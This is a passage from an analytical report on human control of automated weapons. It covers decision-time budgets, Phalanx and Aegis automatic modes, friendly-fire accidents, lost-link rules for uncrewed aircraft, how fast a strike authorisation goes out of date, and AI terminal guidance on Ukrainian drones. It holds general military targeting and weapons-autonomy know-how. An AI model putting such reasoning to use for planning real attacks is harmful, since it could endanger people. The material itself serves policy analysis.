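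This works only if the machine reports lower confidence when it is wrong. The false missile track of April 2003 had met the Patriot's criteria, and a confidence figure beside it might have reassured the crew. Showing the evidence itself may be more useful. On the Vincennes, the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so crew members had to compare successive altitude figures on a small display in the middle of a battle. An arrow pointing upwards would have contradicted the report of a diving fighter. A display should also make clear which of its sources have failed, since an aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF challenge looks much more threatening to someone who believes the equipment is working.

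#### Evidence from elsewhere

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues summarise, found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the machine's answer and verify it independently. Simple explanations can instead increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

An air-defence crew could verify a track by calling the carrier, checking a second radar or tracking for a few more seconds. The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the battery had waited, but a real anti-radiation missile would have killed the people who were waiting. The rule could vary with the situation to limit that risk, requiring a second source for a single unconfirmed track on a quiet night but not for a track in the middle of a barrage. This would have helped with both aircraft in 2003. It would have helped the Gettysburg less, because the ship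 had been under real attack for hours.

#### Rotation

Attention fades quickly when little happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, to simulate watching a radar screen. They began to miss more of the jumps after about half an hour, but alternating half-hours of watching and rest largely prevented the decline. Short shifts are one of the better-tested ways to keep watchers attentive.

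An operator who takes over a console has to rebuild a picture of what is in the air and which equipment is faulty, so frequent handovers make it more likely that someone will forget to pass on a warning. Hawley thinks the Army moves Patriot operators between jobs too often, before they have spent enough time at the console to become truly proficient.

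## Automatic fire under human supervision

Training, a second opinion and a clearer display help only a crew that has time to use them. When missiles arrive faster than a person can decide, nobody can approve each shot. The usual alternative is supervision, in which the weapon fires by itself unless a person stops it.

### The time budget

A crew's time to decide is the time an incoming missile takes to fly from where the radar detects it to the last point where the defenders can still hit it, minus the time their own equipment needs:

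time to decide = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed − system delay

The system delay is the time needed to confirm the track, calculate the shot and get an interceptor to the target. In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar detects a missile at 25 km, the ship cannot hit anything closer than 1 km, and the system delay is 15 seconds. The missile travels 24 km before it is too close to hit.

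| Closing speed | Flight time over 24 km | Time to decide, one missile | Time per missile, eight arriving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 80 s | 65 s | about 8 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 24 s | 9 s | about 1 s |

The last column assumes that one operator approves eight shots one after another. The 15-second delay is the same for faster missiles, so a missile just over three times as fast leaves the crew only a seventh as much time.

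An operator who has time to approve fire against one missile may not have time to approve each shot against several. If a careful approval takes 10 seconds, one operator can handle a single missile at up to 960 m/s. With eight missiles, the limit falls to about 250 m/s, roughly the cruising speed of an airliner. The operator could save time by approving all eight tracks as one raid, but would then also approve a shot at any friendly aircraft the computer had mistaken for a missile.

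The time available also allows only one attempt. To leave time for a second shot, the ship must make its first interception further out, say at 10 km. Even if the equipment is no slower at that distance, the crew has 35 seconds against the slower missile and none against the faster one.

A detection range of 25 km is realistic for a missile that skims the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship at longer distances. With an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is about 28 km. A more powerful radar on the ship does not extend that range, but a radar plane does. If a plane reports the missile at 100 km, the crew has 84 seconds even if the missile flies at 1,000 m/s. A navy can therefore use radar planes to give crews more time to decide, though the planes are expensive and may be elsewhere when the missile comes.

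### How crews switch to automatic fire

The Phalanx gun has a manual and an automatic mode. In manual mode, its computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator approves by firing the gun. In automatic mode, the computer chooses the target, opens fire and assesses whether the target is still a threat. The operator can only override it, and can do so from a panel in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat.

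*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust by hand. None of these checks identifies the object, and guns of this class rarely have identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, so crews usually load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft to mark out where it is safe to fire.

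A supervisor can add knowledge of what other aircraft are nearby, but has little time to use it. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the gun under automatic control ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600 metres. A missile at 300 m/s covers the 5,500 metres between those ranges in about 18 seconds, and one at 1,000 m/s in under six.

The Aegis combat system controls long-range missiles, so its mistakes can cause harm much farther away. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, says that Aegis cuts the time from detection to engagement to seconds. Operators select a weapon, and the computer calculates the timing, the intercept point and the firing parameters.

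Crews make many of the decisions beforehand by writing rules, called doctrine, for how the computer should react to certain kinds of track. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ships' combat systems in general, describes doctrine as something people enter by hand to select and adjust automatic reactions. A rule might cover anything that approaches low and fast from a given direction and gives no friendly IFF reply.

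According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, Aegis has four settings. In three of them, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship, although the computer may do much of the preparation. In the fourth, Auto-Special, Aegis fires by itself at any track that matches the doctrine. The crew can block all launches with a key-operated switch. SIPRI reports that the Navy reserves fully automatic operation for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. SIPRI also found that commanders decide when to activate air-defence systems and can stop them at any time, but that too little information is public to compare the rules for different systems.

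Some tanks carry an active protection system, which shoots down rockets and anti-tank missiles just before they hit. The best known is Israel's Trophy. A sensor detects the projectile, a computer calculates its path, and a launcher fires a small rocket or a shotgun-like blast at it. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from as close as 10 metres. People need about 250 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on.

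SIPRI concludes that a person has too little time to authorise or even supervise the shot. The tank's crew can switch the system on before driving into a dangerous street, and off if it malfunctions or soldiers are walking beside the tank. While it is on, every engagement is fully autonomous, even though the people in charge are sitting inside the vehicle.

SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air-defence systems, 63 of which had more than one type. It found only ten countries with active protection systems on their vehicles. There appears to be no newer worldwide count of air-defence systems, and *Meaning-less human control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 such systems, still uses the figure of 89. That figure covers all countries that own the systems, whether or not they use them in automatic mode, and it includes semi-automatic systems.

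### How much harm a fault can do

Supervision allows a weapon to keep up with a fast attack, but it also allows a faulty weapon to keep firing until the supervisor reacts. Scharre lists what determines a weapon's damage potential: the danger of each engagement, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition, the area the weapon can reach, and the delay before someone corrects it. Leaving reach aside, the relationship is roughly:

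damage potential = harm per engagement × the smaller of (magazine size) and (rate of fire × delay before correction)

Suppose a launcher holds 24 missiles and can fire one every four seconds. A software fault makes it treat friendly two-seat jets as enemy missiles, and each shot kills two people.

| Arrangement | Wrong engagements | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, if the crew learns of the mistake before the next shot | 1 | 2 |
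| Supervision, 20 seconds to stop the launcher | 5 | 10 |
| Supervision, 60 seconds to stop it | 15 | 30 |
| Full autonomy | 24 | 48 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every missile hits and that enough friendly jets are within range. The figure for approval also assumes a better-informed crew than the Gettysburg's. Ten ships with this launcher would share the same fault, so they could cause ten times the harm unless the first crew's warning reached the others.

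The number of shots a weapon carries matters most when nobody can intervene. Scharre compares the Harpy, which destroys itself when it attacks, with a hypothetical autonomous drone that uses the same radar-seeking sensor but carries several missiles and returns to base. If the sensor mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, the drone can hit several wrong targets instead of the one that a Harpy can hit.

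For a supervised weapon, the delay usually matters more, and much of it comes from working out what is happening. Scharre describes how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A weapon's supervisor has an easier job in one respect, because they can stop the weapon without diagnosing the fault. But stopping it also removes the ship's protection, so a supervisor who only suspects a fault has a good reason to wait.

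Guns leave even less time than missile launchers. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2017) lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds and a rate of fire of 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute. At the higher rate, continuous fire would empty the magazine in 21 seconds, and the gun would fire 225 rounds in the time a supervisor took to react if that were three seconds. The gun normally fires in bursts, so a crew may be able to stop it during a pause, but only after the first burst.

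#### Choosing when to switch

The harm a faulty automatic system could do has to be weighed against the harm from missiles that would get through if an operator had to approve each shot. In the raid of eight missiles at 300 m/s, an operator who needs 10 seconds per approval can deal with six in the 65 seconds available. If each of the other two kills 20 sailors, 40 die. Automatic fire might stop all eight, but if the supervisor takes 20 seconds to react, a fault in the launcher could kill eight more people than it would under approval.

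On a quiet day, the chance of such a raid might be one in 10,000 and the chance of a fault one in 1,000. Requiring approval would then lead to an expected 0.004 deaths a day from missed missiles, while automatic fire would lead to an extra 0.008 from faults, so the captain should keep the system on approval. If war raises the chance of a raid to one in 20, the expected deaths from missed missiles rise to two a day, and automatic fire is far safer. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but rough estimates would be enough because the two days differ so much.

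The choice of mode may therefore save more lives than anything the supervisor does once firing starts. A captain can often make that choice hours ahead, using intelligence reports and knowledge of friendly flights that the gun's computer doesn't have. But the first attack may come on a day that seemed quiet, with the gun in the wrong mode.

### Accidents, and attacks that met no automatic fire

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at American and British ships off Kuwait. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of fine strips that creates false radar echoes. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

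In the same attack, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester correctly judged that a new radar track was a Silkworm missile, although American jets had been flying home on a similar route and at similar speeds, often without an IFF signal. The ship shot the missile down about a minute and a half after it appeared on radar. The psychologist Gary Klein, who later studied the case, recounts that the crew then waited hours to learn whether they had hit a missile or an American aircraft. The case shows that a trained person can make a difficult judgement in about a minute, but a faster missile would not have left the officer time for it.

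A deadlier accident occurred in October 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast. The Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a sailor. The falling drone was the crew's intended target, but the gun's checks did not account for the ship in the line of fire. A supervisor could have known about that ship, but would have had to foresee the second burst to prevent the accident.

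In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer, the Yugiri, shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still in the gun's range, so the failure was partly human. In 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers. Press reports blamed a computer, but the official inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part. When a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003, the launcher fired on its own once the crew had made it ready. The Vincennes shoot-down was not a case of automatic fire, because the ship's captain decided to fire.

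This is a short list of accidents for a gun with more than four decades of service. But the risk per hour of automatic fire is hard to estimate from it, because crews may use that mode only rarely and navies do not publish how many hours they use it.

Ships have also been hit while their automatic defences were off. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. In July 2006 a missile fired by Hezbollah killed four sailors on the Israeli corvette Hanit. Its crew had reportedly not activated its missile defences, partly because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby and partly because the navy did not expect such a missile. The guns might have missed in both cases. But far more people died on the Stark than in all the Phalanx accidents described above, so comparing modes only by accidental shootings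 makes requiring human approval look safer than it is.

### Guns against drones

Drone attacks have brought automatic guns into cities. *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, published by UNITED24 Media, a news outlet affiliated with the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, reports that Russia launched 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day. Ukraine does not have enough air-defence missiles to fire one at each drone.

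The Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun on a rotating turret. A radar indicates roughly where a drone is, a camera picks it out, and software tracks it and calculates how far ahead of it to aim, allowing for wind. The turret was still in early combat tests in May 2025. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that by October 2026 at least 12 were guarding Kyiv, with eight more planned for the surrounding region. The Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that turrets of this kind had shot down jet-powered drones, which he had initially doubted they could do. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports his remarks and explains that machine vision matters most against fast drones because they leave the operator less time to react.

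The public accounts do not make clear how much the operator decides. UNITED24 Media writes that the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims. That could mean that the operator supervises automatic fire, or that the operator approves the shot and leaves the aiming to the machine. UNITED24 (2026), the fundraising platform itself, mentions "automated fire control", which is also ambiguous.

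An operator would probably have time to approve fire before the drone comes into range. If a radar detects a jet-powered drone 20 km away, flying at 150 m/s, a person has about two minutes to confirm that the track is hostile and authorise the gun to fire once the drone is in range. If the gun can hit the drone between 1,500 and 200 metres away, the drone crosses that zone in under nine seconds. (These are again round numbers for illustration.) At that speed the Ukrainians have to automate the aiming, which is Scharre's essential-operator role, but not the decision to shoot. The number of drones, which can reach hundreds in a night, is a bigger obstacle to approval than their speed.

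Automatic fire is also less risky over Kyiv than over most cities because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022. If a turret mistakes a bird for a drone, it wastes some bullets. The main danger to residents comes from shooting down real drones. An expert told NV that falling wreckage can cause severe civilian casualties, especially if the warhead explodes on the way down.

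Vehicles under attack by small drones have much less time. The US Army has tested a shotgun turret on a self-driving truck, according to an August 2026 report in Tom's Hardware. The turret's range is 10 to 100 metres, which a drone flying at 30 m/s crosses in three seconds. Unless another sensor gives earlier warning, a person has no realistic chance to approve the shot and little more chance to stop it. Some makers still give a person a larger role. *Beretta's New Counter-Drone System Packs Eight Benelli M4 Shotguns* (Newdick, 2026) describes the Italian LIVET turret, which combines AI-assisted tracking with remote operation of the weapon.

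The same guns can often shoot at more than drones. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a robotic machine gun, for one of its mobile air-defence systems. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that the gun's makers market it for use against drones. If a unit uses such a gun against people, shooting the wrong person does far more harm than mistakenly shooting a bird. The reason for automatic fire also disappears, because people on foot take minutes to cross ground that a drone crosses in seconds.

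### Does speed force automation?

The argument from speed is that war is becoming too fast for people, so armies will have to let machines decide when to fire. In its most ambitious version, "hyperwar", both sides' machines respond almost instantly and people make hardly any decisions. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) discuss this prospect in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*. They expect machines to speed up observation, analysis and action, but think the decision itself will still need a human "on the loop" because it requires judgement and experience.

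That is reasonable for a campaign or a planned strike, but it does not help a tank crew with a rocket a tenth of a second away. Scharre calls letting an inattentive person grab the wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic "merely the illusion of control". A supervisor who cannot act in time has no real control either, whatever their judgement and experience.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) offer a more practical rule. Except when there is almost no time, they prefer "management by consent", in which a person approves actions, to "management by exception", in which a person steps in when something goes wrong, because giving consent keeps the operator engaged. Anyone who wants automatic fire must therefore show that there is too little time for consent, and the time budget is a way to show it.

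Cowen and Williams are particularly concerned about hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. At 1,700 m/s, a missile would cover the 24 km in the earlier example in 14 seconds. This is less than the equipment's delay, so removing the crew's decision would not save the ship. The ship would need faster equipment or earlier detection, which would also give the crew time to decide. If the missile were reported at 100 km, they would have 43 seconds.

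Speed is therefore a good argument for automatic defence against some missiles, though it does not by itself justify automatic attack. The defender's time depends on when the enemy fires, whereas an attacker can often choose the moment. A bridge will still be there tomorrow. Even for a target that moves, the attacker's budget is usually longer:

time to decide = time the target stays exposed − flight time of the weapon − system delay

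A mobile missile launcher might stay in the open for 10 minutes. If the staff and equipment need two of those minutes and the weapon needs four to reach the launcher, the commander has four minutes to decide whether to strike. If a drone overhead can hit it within 30 seconds, the commander has seven and a half minutes. Moving weapons closer to the target saves time, which an attacker can use to give the commander longer to decide.

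Customers for automatic guns have made a similar distinction. The South Korean firm DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun for guarding borders and bases, to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM added settings for approval and supervision, and said that every current user had chosen approval, which requires the operator to enter a password before the gun can fire. The gun can detect a person 2.2 km away at night. Walking that distance at 1.5 m/s takes 24 minutes, so the buyers gave up almost nothing by requiring approval.

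Defence against missiles is also an easier case for reasons unrelated to time. Missiles carry nobody, few other objects fly straight at a ship at that speed, and letting one through may kill many people. An attack on a vehicle in a town has none of these advantages. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that systems such as the Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, the Goalkeeper, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons.

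Attackers sometimes have as little time to decide as defenders. A pilot attacking an air-defence site may have to respond to a missile within seconds. If both sides' aircraft can fire on each other automatically, a side that waits for human approval may lose its aircraft first. This is the most plausible argument for automating an attack, but it applies to exchanges of fire that last seconds and would not justify automating the choice of targets on the ground.

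A defensive system can also lead to an attack. According to SIPRI, Trophy can intercept a rocket and calculate where the enemy fired it from. The interception has to be automatic because a person would react too late. Returning fire usually does not have to be automatic, and a crew that takes ten seconds to look at the window the rocket came from may find that the shooter has gone and that a family lives there.

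## Weapons that cannot reach their operator

Even with plenty of time to decide, a person cannot approve or stop an attack if no signal reaches the weapon. Jamming, distance and water can cut the connection. A commander who expects to lose the connection has to decide before launch what the weapon may attack without it.

Jamming tends to be worst near the target, where a pilot most needs the link. A radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. If a drone's pilot is 10 km away and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. As the drone descends, hills, trees and buildings may also block its line of sight to the pilot.

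Distance alone can break the link between a weapon and its operator. Over flat ground, an aircraft 100 km from a 10-metre mast must stay above about 450 metres, or the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. Satellites and relay aircraft extend the range, but an enemy can jam those links too. Under water, ordinary radio signals fade within about a metre. Sound travels much further, but it carries little data and takes ten seconds to cover 15 km.

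An army may also leave out the radio on purpose, because a drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect and gives hackers one fewer way in. Scharre points out that such a weapon can still be hacked, since malicious software can get in during maintenance, for example from a USB stick.

### Three rules for a lost link

Scharre describes three rules an army could give an uncrewed vehicle for when it loses contact. Under a **fail-safe** rule, the vehicle attacks only targets a person has already authorised and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A **fail-dangerous** rule also allows limited lethal force in self-defence. A **fail-deadly** rule allows all of this, plus attacks on new targets the vehicle comes across.

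Suppose an uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its operator on the way to destroy a bridge. An enemy fighter then attacks it, and the aircraft's sensors detect a missile launcher beside a road.

| Rule | The bridge | The fighter | The missile launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Attacks it | Jams it or gets away | Leaves it alone |
| Fail-dangerous | Attacks it | May shoot it down | Leaves it alone |
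| Fail-deadly | Attacks it | May shoot it down | May attack it |

The name "fail-safe" overstates the safety of the first rule, because the aircraft still bombs the bridge even if a column of refugees has started to cross it. A stricter rule would have the aircraft abandon the mission and fly home, as many civilian drones do when they lose their signal. But an enemy could then stop any attack with a jammer.

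The hard part of the fail-dangerous rule is defining an attack. A missile in flight is clear enough, but a fighter that flies close to an uncrewed aircraft may be about to shoot or may only be escorting it away from a border. An uncrewed aircraft without a link cannot get instructions from a superior, as a pilot could, so it can only apply the definition its programmers wrote.

Scharre thinks limited self-defence might be justified, but doubts that armies need uncrewed vehicles that search for new targets on their own. He accepts that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes carry less risk for friendly forces. An enemy who jams an aircraft with a fail-safe rule protects everything except the targets already chosen, but jamming one with a fail-deadly rule protects nothing and cuts contact with the only person who could have called it off.

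### Limits set before launch

According to Scharre, controlling an autonomous system means being able to predict what it will do in the place where it is used and to correct it if it does something else. Without a link to the weapon, nobody can correct it during the attack, so control depends on prediction. Commanders can make prediction easier by limiting the type of target, the area and the time.

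How well a limit on target type works depends on the sensor. A seeker that compares radar signals with a stored library is fairly predictable, because each model of radar transmits in a recognisable pattern. But Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so a match does not always reveal whose radar it is. Neural networks that recognise objects in pictures are harder to predict. Scharre cites a 2015 study in which such networks identified animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in images that looked to people like static or wavy lines.

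A limit on area works only if the weapon can determine its own position. Forces that jam the radio link often jam satellite navigation too, so the limit may fail at the same time as the link. Drones in Ukraine therefore navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, reports that such systems can guide a drone to within a metre of its target. That figure probably applies to good conditions, since snow, smoke and shelling change what the ground looks like.

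A time limit is the most dependable of the three because the weapon needs only a clock. The designer still has to decide what the weapon does when time runs out. A loitering munition can dive into an empty field if it can locate one, and a weapon that just falls may leave live explosives where people could find them.

Limits do not help against a fault that nobody predicted. Scharre recounts that all the onboard computers on eight F-22 fighters failed as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The designers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. The pilots noticed the failure at once, whereas an uncrewed weapon with a similar fault and no link to its operator would carry on with whatever systems still worked.

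### Four ways to attack a radar

Scharre compares four weapons, two real and two hypothetical, that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor, to show how much depends on what a person authorises. The real ones are the American high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM), which flies at a radar that the crew knows about or has good reason to expect, and the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for any radar in its library.

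| Weapon | What a person authorises | Time in the air | Chance to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | An attack on one known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | Only by not firing the next one |
| Harpy | Attacks on matching radars in an area | More than 2.5 hours | Only by not launching the next one |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Each radar, after the drone has found it | Hours for the drone, minutes for its missile | Before every shot |
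| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | Attacks on matching radars in an area | 8 to 24 hours | None until it returns |

Time in the air matters because a weapon whose sensor confuses friendly and enemy radars does harm only if it comes across a friendly one. A HARM has a few minutes and a narrow field of view in which to encounter one, while a Harpy has hours and a wide area. (Allen's CSIS article gives the Harpy nine hours, well above Scharre's figure, but may describe a newer version.) The drone that attacks without requesting approval could also do the most damage, since it carries several missiles.

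The judgement an operator makes before launch also depends on the weapon. Someone firing a HARM can consider whether the target radar stands next to a block of flats, while someone launching a Harpy can only judge in general whether attacking radars in the area is worth the likely harm. A person who approves each of the drone's shots can see the radar and its surroundings first.

Someone who chooses a single target can still choose the wrong one. On 24 March 2003, an American F-16 fired a HARM at a Patriot battery in Iraq whose radar had locked on to the jet. The mistake was limited to one missile, and nobody was hurt.

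Scharre also distinguishes these weapons by how armies would use them in a crisis. Nobody sends a Harpy on patrol, because it doesn't come back, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A reusable drone could patrol a border for weeks before any fighting. If it can attack without approval, a commander who sends it out with its weapons active has let its software partly determine whether a war begins. The radar it finds might be a lawful target in wartime but one that no government wanted to hit that day.

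A drone that asks for approval to strike can work with a slow link. Suppose jamming leaves it only 10 kilobits a second, which is far too little for live video. It could still send a 20-kilobyte picture in 16 seconds, and the reply is only a yes or no. A radar crew usually can't switch off and drive away in that time. Scharre suggests that the person who answers could sit in a crewed aircraft or vehicle some way behind the drone, since jam-resistant radios have a limited range. An army that says it has no link may therefore only lack the bandwidth for video, which is a much weaker reason to do without approval.

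### The tanks that scattered

The Pentagon's "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, falls between a single radar and every radar in an area. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, tests the term with an example. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. Tan writes that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original order, and that it would be unclear whether the commander who gave that order was responsible for an unlawful attack.

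If the drone's flight takes ten minutes, the tanks have had half an hour to move by the time it arrives. At 30 km/h they could be anywhere within 15 km of where the reconnaissance crew saw them, an area of about 700 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank in that area cannot determine from the tank's shape whether it was part of the formation. The tank might belong to another enemy unit or to the brigade's own side.

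Before launch, the commander can specify what the drones should do if the tanks separate. The drones could attack only if they find the tanks still together. They could attack single tanks that a reconnaissance drone has followed continuously since the order, so that each target is still one the commander chose. Or they could attack any tank inside a boundary. In that last case, the commander has authorised a type of target in an area, and the swarm is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition even though the mission began with a particular formation.

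Enemy tanks are lawful targets almost wherever they are, so it matters little if the weapon hits one from the neighbouring battalion. The more serious danger is to civilians, because tanks that scatter to find cover drive into woods, farmyards and villages. A commander who judged that the attack would endanger no civilians was assessing a formation in the open, and that judgement may be wrong for a tank parked against the wall of a house.

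### How quickly an authorisation ages

A simple calculation shows how fast such a judgement goes out of date. Suppose nobody is near a target when a commander checks, and civilians then arrive at random at an average rate of *k* an hour. Divide the time since the check, *t*, into *n* short intervals. The chance that nobody arrives in one interval is about 1 − *kt*/*n*, and the chance that nobody arrives in any of them is that figure multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals get shorter, the result approaches exp(−*kt*). So:

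chance that at least one civilian has arrived = 1 − exp(−*kt*)

At one arrival every two hours, *k* is 0.5. The chance is 8% after ten minutes and 63% after two hours.

The formula counts people who have already left, so it overstates the danger on a road where nobody stops. If visitors stay 30 minutes on average, the chance that somebody is there at a given moment levels off at 22%.

| Time since the check | Somebody has arrived | Somebody is there now (average stay of 30 minutes) |
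|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 4.5 minutes (a HARM's flight) | 4% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 8% | 7% |
| 20 minutes | 15% | 11% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 22% |
| 2.5 hours (a Harpy's flight) | 71% | 22% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 22% |

The 22% is also the risk at a place that nobody has checked. In this example, a check has lost most of its value after an hour. The middle column is closer to the truth when people stay much longer than half an hour, as a family that moves into an empty farmhouse does. Both columns understate the risk for the Harpy, because they assume that somebody checked the surroundings of the radar it eventually hits, and the operator did not know which radar that would be.

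A commander can solve the formula for time to set a limit on when to attack. To keep the chance of a new arrival below 5% at this rate, the attack must come within about six minutes. On a road with one arrival every 20 hours, perhaps because of a curfew, the limit is about an hour. Both limits depend on *k*. Staff can estimate it by watching the place for a day, but it may change completely when fighting starts and people flee. People also arrive in groups. If a bus brings forty people at once, the same average number of civilians means fewer arrivals, but each arrival puts more people at risk.

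Other parts of the commander's judgement go out of date at different rates. A target identified as a bridge will still be one a week later, but a crew may surrender within a minute. If a ceasefire begins in the third hour of a long patrol, every later attack violates it, and nobody can update a weapon that has no communications link.

### The last stretch of a drone's flight in Ukraine

Most of the AI-guided drones in the Ukraine war lose contact with their operator for only seconds. They use a technique called terminal guidance. A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone towards the front by radio, finds a target in the video and marks it. Software then tracks the marked part of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming or a row of trees cuts the link, the drone completes the attack without the pilot's control.

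A drone that loses its link after an operator has selected the target is still semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. The Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, describes Russian and Ukrainian drones that could home in on a target after losing the link but could not tell targets apart on their own. Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025, also strikes on its own after operators have determined the target, according to its developers. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, found that pilots still flew the drones by hand, with neural networks handling the final approach.

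Terminal guidance leaves little time for an authorisation to become outdated. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to reach its target, and at the rate used above, the chance of a new arrival in that time is 0.3%. The greater problem is that the operator loses the picture when it would have been clearest. If the F-15E crew over Serbia had lost their link 20 seconds before impact and software had kept the weapon on course, it would have hit the church.

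A mission near Kharkiv shows how poor an operator's view can be. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which retells a Reuters report, a pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 km away. He says there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without the additional guidance. The uncertainty about the target matters as much as the hit, because the battlefield is full of wrecks and decoys.

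#### How much it improves accuracy

The most frequently quoted figures come from CSIS. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, the think tank found that terminal guidance raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of about seven. Guidance also reduces the need for highly skilled pilots, who are scarce. Breaking Defense (2025) gives a more modest estimate that guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit, which matches the low end of the CSIS range.

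These are estimates from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. The crews who received guided drones first may have been the better ones, and manufacturers benefit from a high figure. Drones have also improved for other reasons. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine’s Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%* that Ukrainian combat drones in general have become more effective, whether or not they use AI, so comparing old drones with new ones would overstate the software's effect. The software still very likely improves the hit rate, because a drone that keeps steering after losing its signal must hit more often than one that drifts off.

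A hit rate also doesn't show whether pilots marked the right targets, which a commander should want to know. It measures only how often a drone reaches the object its pilot marked, so a strike on a school bus would count as a hit if the pilot had marked the bus.

#### How common it is

Guided drones were rare until recently. Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine bought about 10,000 in 2024, or 0.5% of its drones, and quotes an estimate that the military wanted to raise the share to half in 2025. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports an announcement in late July that the country would receive 33,000 AI guidance kits. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's use in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month, so the kits would have equipped about five days' supply.

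According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance became widespread on small FPV drones in 2025 and spread in 2026 to fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, which fly further behind the front. An analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment described the same development in August 2026, saying in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* that more and more Ukrainian drones can complete an attack after Russian jamming has cut them off from their operators.

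#### The airfield raid of June 2025

Ukraine's best-known use of such drones was Operation Spiderweb, in which small quadcopters attacked bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final targets on their screens. Each drone could use AI to adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact.

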